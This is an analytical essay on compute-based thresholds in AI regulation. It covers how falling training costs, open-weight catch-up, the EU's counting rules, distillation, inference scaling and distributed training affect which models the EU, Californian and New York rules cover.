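The formula assumes that the compute needed falls at the same rate at every scale. If some efficiency gains are smaller in smaller runs, as experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest, the compute needed for an ability will take longer to fall below the threshold. The formula also gives the earliest time at which a developer with the best methods and data could train such a model below the threshold. On the other hand, the first developer to reach an ability may have used more compute than necessary. If half would have been enough, and the compute needed falls threefold each year, it will drop below the threshold about seven and a half months sooner.

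GPT-4 provides a check on this. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Epoch estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a model as capable as GPT-4 should have been possible below the threshold within about eight months. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. It scores 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, against 126 for the first version of GPT-4. The compute needed for GPT-4's level of ability had therefore fallen more than sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8 times a year. The true rate was probably higher, since DeepSeek-V3 is the better model and an earlier one may have matched GPT-4 with just as little compute.

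### Who reaches a new ability first

These times make a fixed threshold look short-lived, but the largest developers can also use better methods to build more capable models than before. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) call this the performance effect: each developer gets a more capable model for the same money. They also describe an access effect, in which an existing ability becomes cheaper and more developers can reach it. They measure ability per dollar, so cheaper chips count as well as better algorithms. Together, for example, these cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

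Their model has three kinds of developer. Large investors build the most capable models, smaller companies spend substantial amounts without trying to lead, and individuals or academic groups can afford very little. Each group's spending stays constant from year to year, all of them have the same methods, and none can use another's models. As efficiency improves, the large investors are the first to reach a new ability, X. By the time the smaller companies reach X, the large investors have reached a more advanced ability, Y. Individuals and academic groups reach X last. The order never changes because efficiency gains help every group.

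A dangerous ability will therefore usually appear first in a model trained with a great deal of compute. That model will be above the threshold, so its developer will have to report on it and, in the EU, test it. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious or careless developers can reproduce the ability a critical period. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, or to have the leading companies build security tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. For the worst abilities, Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, also consider limiting irresponsible developers' access to compute to gain more time. A stronger model doesn't always help the defender, though. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker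 one.

On this view, a threshold can serve much of its purpose by catching the first model with a dangerous ability, even if it misses later ones. The t in the formula is then how much warning a government gets. Dangers that first appear later give more warning, as long as the largest training runs keep growing. If the compute needed to reproduce an ability falls threefold each year, a danger that first appears at 10^26 FLOP gives 2.1 years of warning before anyone can reproduce it below 10^25. One that first appears a year later, in a run five times as large, gives 3.6 years.

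Pilz and colleagues list most of the exceptions to this argument. Specialised models can be dangerous at very low compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took in the same year, so a dangerous biological tool could appear far below any general threshold without a larger model giving warning first. In some tasks, more ability eventually stops being useful, and followers then catch up with the leaders. Real developers also depart from the assumptions of their model. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead. But some developers publish their models' parameters, which gives everyone else the same ability at once.

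### How long the warning lasts in practice

Open-weight models give a way to test this. According to Epoch AI, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and measured the time since the leading model was last not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

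Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models. The lag also seems longer for at least one dangerous ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber abilities, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model.

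At least for open-weight models, then, the leaders do get there first, as Pilz and colleagues predict. The four-month lag gives much less warning than most of the times in the table, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the lag measures how soon somebody catches up with any amount of compute and the table covers only catching up below a threshold. Some of the followers were, however, below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 148 on the index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 150, and the uncertainty in the two scores is larger than the difference between them. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell tenfold a year, it should have taken about ten months before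 a model could match GPT-5 with less than 10^25 FLOP.

One pair of models can't establish a rate, especially when Epoch calls the compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Moonshot may also have learned from stronger models' outputs, which would violate the assumption that each developer has only its own models. Either way, if GPT-5's developer had told a government about a new danger in August 2025, the government would have had about half a year before a model of roughly similar general ability was free to download. After that, people who wanted to misuse that model didn't need to train anything, so a threshold on training compute couldn't identify them.

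### Dangerous models below the line, ordinary models above it

A fixed threshold can miss models that deserve attention and catch models that don't. DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the first failure, though it probably isn't dangerous. If GPT-4's abilities justified scrutiny in 2023, then DeepSeek-V3's did in 2024, because it was the better model. But it was trained with a third of the threshold's compute, so the EU's presumption didn't apply to it. Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points above GPT-4, nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and is still below the threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 3 percent below the threshold, too close for an outsider to tell which side it is on.

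The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already fail to separate frontier models by capability. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 is at five times the threshold and GPT-5 is a third below it, yet GPT-5 scores higher. California and New York also count post-training compute, so OpenAI's own total for GPT-5 could be higher than Epoch's. But if Epoch's estimate is right, a law based on the threshold would cover Grok 4 and not the more capable GPT-5.

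It is hard to count the models above the threshold. In mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it thought fell below that level but couldn't rule out. It considered only nine of the 33 estimates precise. When a developer had published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. The 33 include OpenAI's and Google's leading models of the time, but also Inflection-2 from 2023, the first Mistral Large, a model from the oil company Aramco and several video generators. Many of these were well behind the frontier by then.

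For later years there are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, first projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest one took roughly 90 percent of the total. A thousand simulated runs gave these medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

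| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The medians imply about 22 new models above the European threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A separate projection by Epoch AI agrees fairly well for the higher threshold, with around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning used Epoch's database, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the projections had used separate data. The true counts for 2020 to 2023 also fell inside Kumar and Manning's intervals, but they had fitted their method to data from those years.

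The medians are probably too low because the database covers only notable models. But they could overstate the European regulator's workload, because some of the models will never be on sale in the EU. Either way, the trend is clear enough to show that if the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, most models above it will soon be behind the frontier.

The EU has a remedy for this second failure. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. This reduces the burden created by catching a harmless model, although the Commission still has to review the argument.

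### Raising the line or lowering it

Officials have reason to raise a threshold when ordinary models exceed it and to lower it when dangerous models fall below it. Suppose one official wants the threshold to follow the frontier, another wants it to mark a fixed level of ability, and both start at 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the first official's threshold should be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the second official's should be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of the first.

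The lower figure would be very hard to administer. It is about the amount of compute used to train BLOOM in 2022, and at the price that Heim and Koessler assume for an H100, such a run costs roughly $260,000. Universities and small companies can afford that, and most of their models would be harmless because they would use older methods or poorer data. A falling threshold has to follow what the best developers can do with a given amount of compute, but it applies to everyone who uses that much.

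Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma, and they argue that efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. It might fall more slowly if society gets better at coping with a given ability, or if defenders gain more from it than attackers. Regulators might also learn that models they had worried about are safe, which would justify raising the threshold. Cheaper chips don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, but they let more developers afford to train one. A regulator could raise the threshold to spare those developers, but it would be accepting more risk.

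A fixed threshold lets developers know years ahead whether a planned model will be covered. Regulators can review the threshold from time to time and still keep most of that certainty. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether it needs to change, which is quick for a regulator but reasonable if open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. But frequent reviews don't determine whether the threshold should go up or down.

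A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the largest model. In a rule Kumar and Manning describe, the regulator would look at the largest existing model and, for the next three months, cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. They forecast that this would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, a steady workload. If new dangers appear first at the frontier, these are also the models a government most needs to see early.

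The weakness of such a rule is that one unusually large training run raises the threshold for everyone. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would barely be covered, and Kimi K2.5 would fall below the threshold by a factor of almost nine. If the rule covered only models within half an order of magnitude of the largest (a factor of about 3.2), GPT-5 would not be covered either. The regulator would also have to know how much compute was used to train the largest model, and many developers no longer disclose this. As Kumar and Manning note, the choice depends partly on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it is hard to see why it should matter that a larger model exists elsewhere.

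In principle, a threshold in effective compute would avoid the conflict, because a fixed figure would keep corresponding to the same level of ability. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Researchers haven't agreed on which measure of performance to use or when in training to apply it, and outsiders would need information about a company's methods that it has good reason to keep secret. Companies can use effective compute internally to decide when to test a model. A regulator who could measure it reliably would already know much about what the model can do.

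### What the EU and California can change

The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under powers granted in the original legislation. The European Parliament or the member states can block such an act. Article 51 requires the Commission to use this power when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of what might make a change necessary. Better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

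Other wording in the Act supports raising the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler take this to mean whichever models are at the frontier at the time. On that reading, DeepSeek-V3 didn't belong above the threshold in December 2024, regardless of how it compared with GPT-4, because better models already existed.

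Erben and colleagues have recommended that the EU raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and set up periodic reviews, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The Act contains no formula for adjusting the threshold, which Ansari still described in April 2026 as a static 10^25. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, the higher threshold would cut the number of models above the line at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's compute is right, models like it would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission would have to designate them individually on other grounds.

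In California, only the legislature can change the figure, since it is part of the law's definition of a frontier model. SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology review that definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. New York's amendment of March 2026 suggests that a state can rewrite its definitions fairly quickly when lawmakers and companies want the change. But a yearly recommendation followed by a bill will usually take longer than open-weight developers currently need to catch up with the frontier.

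## Does computing spent outside the main training run escape the count?

A compute threshold applies to a total, so a rule has to define which operations count toward it. Developers also use computing before and after the main training run, for experiments, generating synthetic training data, reinforcement learning, and every answer the finished model gives. The more of this computing the rule leaves out, the more capable a model can be at a given official total.

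The EU's answers are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

### What the EU counts

In general, a developer should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and must include any that directly changes the parameters. The developer makes a first estimate before pre-training starts and tracks the total for as long as it works on the model, even after release. If later training takes a model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

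| Stage | Counts towards the 10^25 line | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | | Exploratory research that only teaches the staff something; failed trials of synthetic data |
| Pre-training | The whole run | Calculations repeated to save memory |
| Post-training | All compute that updates the parameters | Training separate models that score the answers |
| Synthetic data | Generating data that isn't public, including what the developer throws away | Generating data that is public |
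| Distillation | Training the student model; generating private data for it | Training the teacher model |
| Building on existing parameters | The compute that produced those parameters | |
| Testing | | Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Use | | Answering users after release |

The entry for synthetic data includes discarded samples, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

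The guidelines on counting don't mention reinforcement learning, though developers now rely on it heavily. In this stage the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The adjustment clearly counts. Writing the attempts is a form of inference, but under the general rule it seems to count too, since the model couldn't improve without them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from one takes about 6. If the model learns from only one attempt in ten, writing takes about 20 operations per parameter for every 6 spent on learning, so a count that left out the writing would miss more than three quarters of the stage's compute.

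Developers may estimate compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25. For a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that margin could decide whether the developer notifies the Commission. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's research centre, calls for standard methods and discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including undeclared ones.

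A second, lower threshold determines whether a model is "general-purpose". The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The count for this threshold is narrower and includes only compute that directly updates the parameters, so it excludes compute spent generating synthetic data.

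The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models after looking at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is a rule of thumb, since a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^23 in July, but the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the higher threshold of 10^25 as "currently under review".

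### Research computing and the case of GPT-5

Experiments are the largest item that the EU leaves out. Before the run that produces a named model, companies try out ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases that finding on the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish when they went public. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* had already concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

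Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If final training runs took less than half of the first amount, they accounted for at most 30 percent of the company's computing bill. The rest would not appear in the count for any released model, except for compute used to generate synthetic data for that model's training.

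I don't think this makes the exclusion a mistake.

Experiments give a developer knowledge rather than a more capable set of parameters, and nobody could say how much of a failed trial's compute to attribute to each later model. But leaving experiments out of the count limits what an official can infer from it. Two developers can report the same total even if one used several times as much compute as the other on experiments to learn how to train its model.

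The compute counted for a model can fall while the developer's total compute rises, as probably happened with GPT-5. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argued that GPT-5 had probably needed a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training. Total development compute probably still rose, since OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

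Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch's estimate for the model is 6.6 × 10^25, a fifteenth of that. Post-training compute counts in the EU, California and New York, so OpenAI was not escaping a rule. It had found that post-training added more ability per operation. Epoch expected the next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale post-training further, so the dip may be weak evidence about the long-run trend.

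### Distillation: ability from somebody else's computing

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. The teacher's developer has already used the computing needed to discover how to solve the problems, and the student only has to learn from worked solutions.

The EU's rules leave out most of that earlier compute. Suppose a teacher model with 900 billion active parameters, trained with 10^26 FLOP, generates 10 billion tokens of private training data for a student model with 90 billion active parameters. Generating the data takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the student on it takes another 5.4 × 10^21. The student's developer counts both toward the student's total, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher.

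Published experiments suggest that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can save a great deal of compute for particular skills. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 27 to 50 percent. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gives a more direct comparison. On the same competition, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47 percent, while one trained on R1's outputs scored 73. The competition has only 30 questions, though. Both students were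 also capable models before distillation, so these results don't show that distillation can replace pre-training.

The Commission seems to have changed its position on counting the compute used to train teacher models. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting it and notes that the Commission's draft guidelines did so. The paper also warns that narrow counting rules let developers leave out substantial parts of the work. But counting the teacher's compute in full would produce strange results. A small company that bought a few thousand answers from a frontier model would have a total above 10^26 FLOP, and it would usually have no way of knowing the figure.

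CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, concludes more broadly that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models may soon make training compute a poor proxy for risk. That is probably right for distilled models. But a frontier model used as the teacher will normally have crossed the compute threshold, so distillation mainly shortens the time regulators have between the first dangerous model and smaller models that can match it.

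### When somebody else modifies the model

The company that fine-tunes a model often isn't the one that trained it. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too.

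The fraction is deliberately high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will fall below it, which spares thousands of small companies. The experiment with 1,000 questions nearly doubled a test score with less than 1/40,000 of the compute needed to reach that threshold. Fine-tuning that adds a dangerous skill could take just as little compute. The Commission would then have to rely on the wording about significant change, and a compute count can't help it apply that wording.

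The rule can also leave a model with nobody responsible for its total. If a second company used 4 × 10^23 FLOP to improve DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the combined figure would be about 1.01 × 10^25, just over the threshold. But that adds only 4 percent to the original, so the second company wouldn't normally become a provider, and DeepSeek doesn't have to count work that others do independently. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also don't specify whether several modifications by the same company add up towards the one-third cutoff.

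### How computing at the time of use raises ability

Unlike the methods described so far, spending more compute on inference improves a model's output without changing its parameters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential from parallel methods. In sequential scaling, the model writes out a longer chain of reasoning, checking and revising as it goes. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, then either takes the most common answer or uses some test to choose the best. Developers can combine the two by letting the model explore several lines of reasoning and continue the promising ones. They can also build agents, which are models that work in a loop with software tools and a memory, and have several work on one task.

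The benefit of repeated attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a more than 99 percent chance in 500. More attempts don't help if the chance of success on each attempt is zero.

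Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A computer can immediately check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but testing a laboratory procedure may take weeks. Extra inference should therefore increase dangerous cyber abilities more than biological ones, at least when it is spent on many attempts.

This suggests that a developer could train a smaller model and make up the difference with more computing at the time of use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. The smaller model's training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold. Ansari offers no measurements to support these figures, so they are best read as an illustration.

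### How far the trade-off holds, and what it costs

The evidence is clearer on how accuracy grows with inference compute than on how much training compute inference can replace. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a repeatedly observed pattern in which accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. If the first tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, the next adds about ten more but requires ten times as much additional compute. They also cite work in which more inference lowered accuracy, and note that for older models, taking a majority vote among many answers often gained too little to justify the extra compute. In the s1 experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's mathematics score from 50 to 57 percent by making it reason for longer, a much smaller gain than fine-tuning had produced.

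Ho and Berg's tenfold figure for reasoning models may be the closest thing to an exchange rate between inference and training compute, but it includes the effects of both changed post-training and longer answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of inference.

Whether someone would want to make the trade depends on how many answers they need. If parameters and training tokens shrink by the same factor, as the Chinchilla result recommends, the larger of Ansari's two models might have 900 billion parameters and the smaller 90 billion. Suppose an answer takes 10,000 tokens and the smaller model needs 1,000 attempts to match one answer from the larger.

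- The larger model uses 2 × (9 × 10^11) × 10^4, or 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP, per answer.
- The smaller model uses a tenth of that per attempt and 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP for all 1,000 attempts.
- The smaller model saved 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training, which the extra inference uses up after about 56 million answers.

A company that serves the public would quickly pass that number of queries, since Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put usage of these systems at billions of queries a day. It would do better to train the larger model, which the threshold would cover. Someone who needs a few thousand answers to hard questions would save nearly all of the 10^26 FLOP. Unfortunately, a person looking for software flaws to exploit fits that description better than an ordinary business does.

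The calculation depends heavily on the assumed 1,000 attempts, and inference prices are falling. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report an estimated 90 percent drop in the cost per unit of inference over 18 months.

### From governing training to governing use

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that the consequences for policy depend on where the extra inference happens. If developers use it mainly when serving customers, the first systems to match human experts could be very expensive to run, so few people would have them initially. Releasing or stealing a model's parameters would matter less, because whoever obtained them would still need the computing to use them well. Training-compute thresholds would no longer work as intended.

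Ord finds the effects harder to predict if developers use inference inside their own laboratories to train the next model. A model gives better answers when it thinks for a long time. The developer can train it to give those better answers quickly, then let the improved model think for a long time again. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, improved in this way. At worst, the cycle could become a form of rapid self-improvement inside a company. The EU's broad rule on synthetic data should cover much of the compute in such a cycle, provided the developer counts the discarded attempts and keeps adding the compute to one model's total.

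No current threshold covers the first case. Ansari found that the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code all attach duties to training compute and none to inference. The thresholds in California and New York, which Ansari didn't examine, also count only training. Some duties do cover a model's use, such as New York's reports on internal use and the EU's duties on systemic risk, which last as long as the model exists. But training compute triggers these duties, so heavy use of a model below the threshold does not.

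Ansari then assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. For instance, cloud companies could identify customers who buy unusual amounts of inference, as some researchers have proposed for training. Verifiers could check that a data center is running the model its owner claims, or examine the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. For fifteen of the twenty, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially, but this does not show that a regulator could depend on it.

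The ratings assume a fairly cooperative company. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. The ratings also come from commercial services, and Ansari treats the use of open-weight models on people's own machines as a gap in coverage. One person made the original ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

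Monitoring inference would intrude on more people than monitoring training does. A large training run is one identifiable customer's job and lasts for weeks. Inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them from other software, and inspecting them means reading what people ask. Lighter monitoring could record only how much computing each customer uses, but it would then be hard to distinguish one user with a difficult problem from a company with many ordinary customers.

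### Does dangerous inference need a large cluster?

Barnett gives a reason for hope. If making a model dangerous takes a great deal of inference, people may be able to do it only with a large amount of hardware, in clusters that governments would already be monitoring under the regime he proposes.

Running one copy of a model takes very little hardware. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, by Barnett's figures, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen H100s would hold the parameters, and sixteen, usually two servers, would leave some memory for the calculations. Renting sixteen costs about $700 a day at the price Heim and Koessler assume.

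Those sixteen chips can also do a fair amount of inference. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so this estimate assumes they run at 10 percent of their top speed. Together they would perform about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP a second and finish one of the 1,000-attempt answers from the example above in 19 minutes, or about 75 a day. Ten thousand such answers a day would take roughly 2,100 chips, and a million a day would take more than 200,000.

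| Hard answers per day, 1,000 attempts each | H100s needed | Compared with the revoked US cluster test (about 100,000 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 16 | Far below |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | Far below |
| 1,000,000 | 210,000 | Above |

Barnett's reply therefore holds for dangers that come from scale, such as running an enormous number of agents at once, but not for a danger that needs only a few good answers, such as finding one serious flaw in widely used software. A wide range of cases falls between these two, where the cluster is expensive but unremarkable and only a very low limit would help. The treaty proposal that starts monitoring at 16 H100s would cover these cases, but it would also mean monitoring a great many ordinary businesses. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, Barnett thinks governments would have to gather up even clusters of this size, and that containing the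 danger might then be prohibitively difficult.

Any such limit would also weaken with time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Hardware with the same operations per second could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Some open models also need no cluster and can run on a personal computer. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, partly because these models are so close behind the leading ones.

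## Can a frontier model be trained without one large data center?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives to training in one large cluster. A large company can train one model across several of its own data centers, as the biggest companies already do. Many owners can also pool their hardware over the internet. This works too, but the largest such run used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4.

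### One company with many sites

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes part of a batch of training text. Each group then calculates a gradient, a list of how much each parameter should change. The groups average their gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment, then move on to the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update each other several times a second, which is much easier inside one building.

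The main reason to split a training run across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites projections that training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can supply. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said some sites could easily support one gigawatt, but even five would take some work.

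Epoch worked out how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt cluster across 23 sites. Each site would be a data center near a gas power plant in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. Running at 30 percent of peak speed for 100 days, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

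The difficulty is keeping 23 copies of the model synchronized. Epoch imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active on any one token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes about 1.8 million updates, so each update has to finish in about 4.8 seconds. Exchanging gradients can take at most about a quarter of a second per update if it is to slow the run by no more than 5 percent.

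- A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
- At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits, which takes about 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second.

The total is a little under the limit. A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but its cost is small for a project of this size. Epoch estimates $410 million for the fiber and switches, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

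This depends on batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a figure Epoch extrapolated from much smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each update would have to finish in 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would nearly double the training time unless the chips could keep calculating during it.

Companies have begun to do this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, which Epoch suspects were close together, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes two regions where Google's largest AI data centers are near each other. In one, around Council Bluffs, Iowa, three sites are about 15 miles apart and a fourth is about 50 miles away. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push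 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks to link data centers.

Epoch still expects companies to choose a single campus when they can get enough power for it. Spreading training over long links adds points of failure, makes the engineering harder and requires permits in several states. A future training method might also need more communication than the links can carry. However, utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer, and requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months. Epoch guesses that companies will use single sites up to about a gigawatt and spread out when they need more than ten gigawatts.

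This kind of distributed training does little to weaken compute-based oversight. One company owns all the sites, knows the total compute, and has to compare it with the legal threshold just as it would for a single site. Even the smallest site in Epoch's plan would hold about 110,000 chips with a combined top speed of 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than five times the cluster limit in the revoked American order.

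### Why the internet is too slow

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, a hundred-millionth of what Epoch's fiber would carry. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this means for ordinary data parallelism. Each participant has to send a gradient and receive one, so the largest model it can train is

parameters = (bandwidth × time per exchange) / (2 × bits per parameter)

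At 60 megabits per second and the usual 32 bits per parameter, a ten-minute exchange is long enough for a model with about 600 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 700 times larger. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take eight days. Its training needed about 235,000 updates, so with an exchange for each update, the whole run would last roughly 5,000 years.

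Even ten minutes per exchange is generous. A run with 235,000 updates would spend four and a half years on communication alone.

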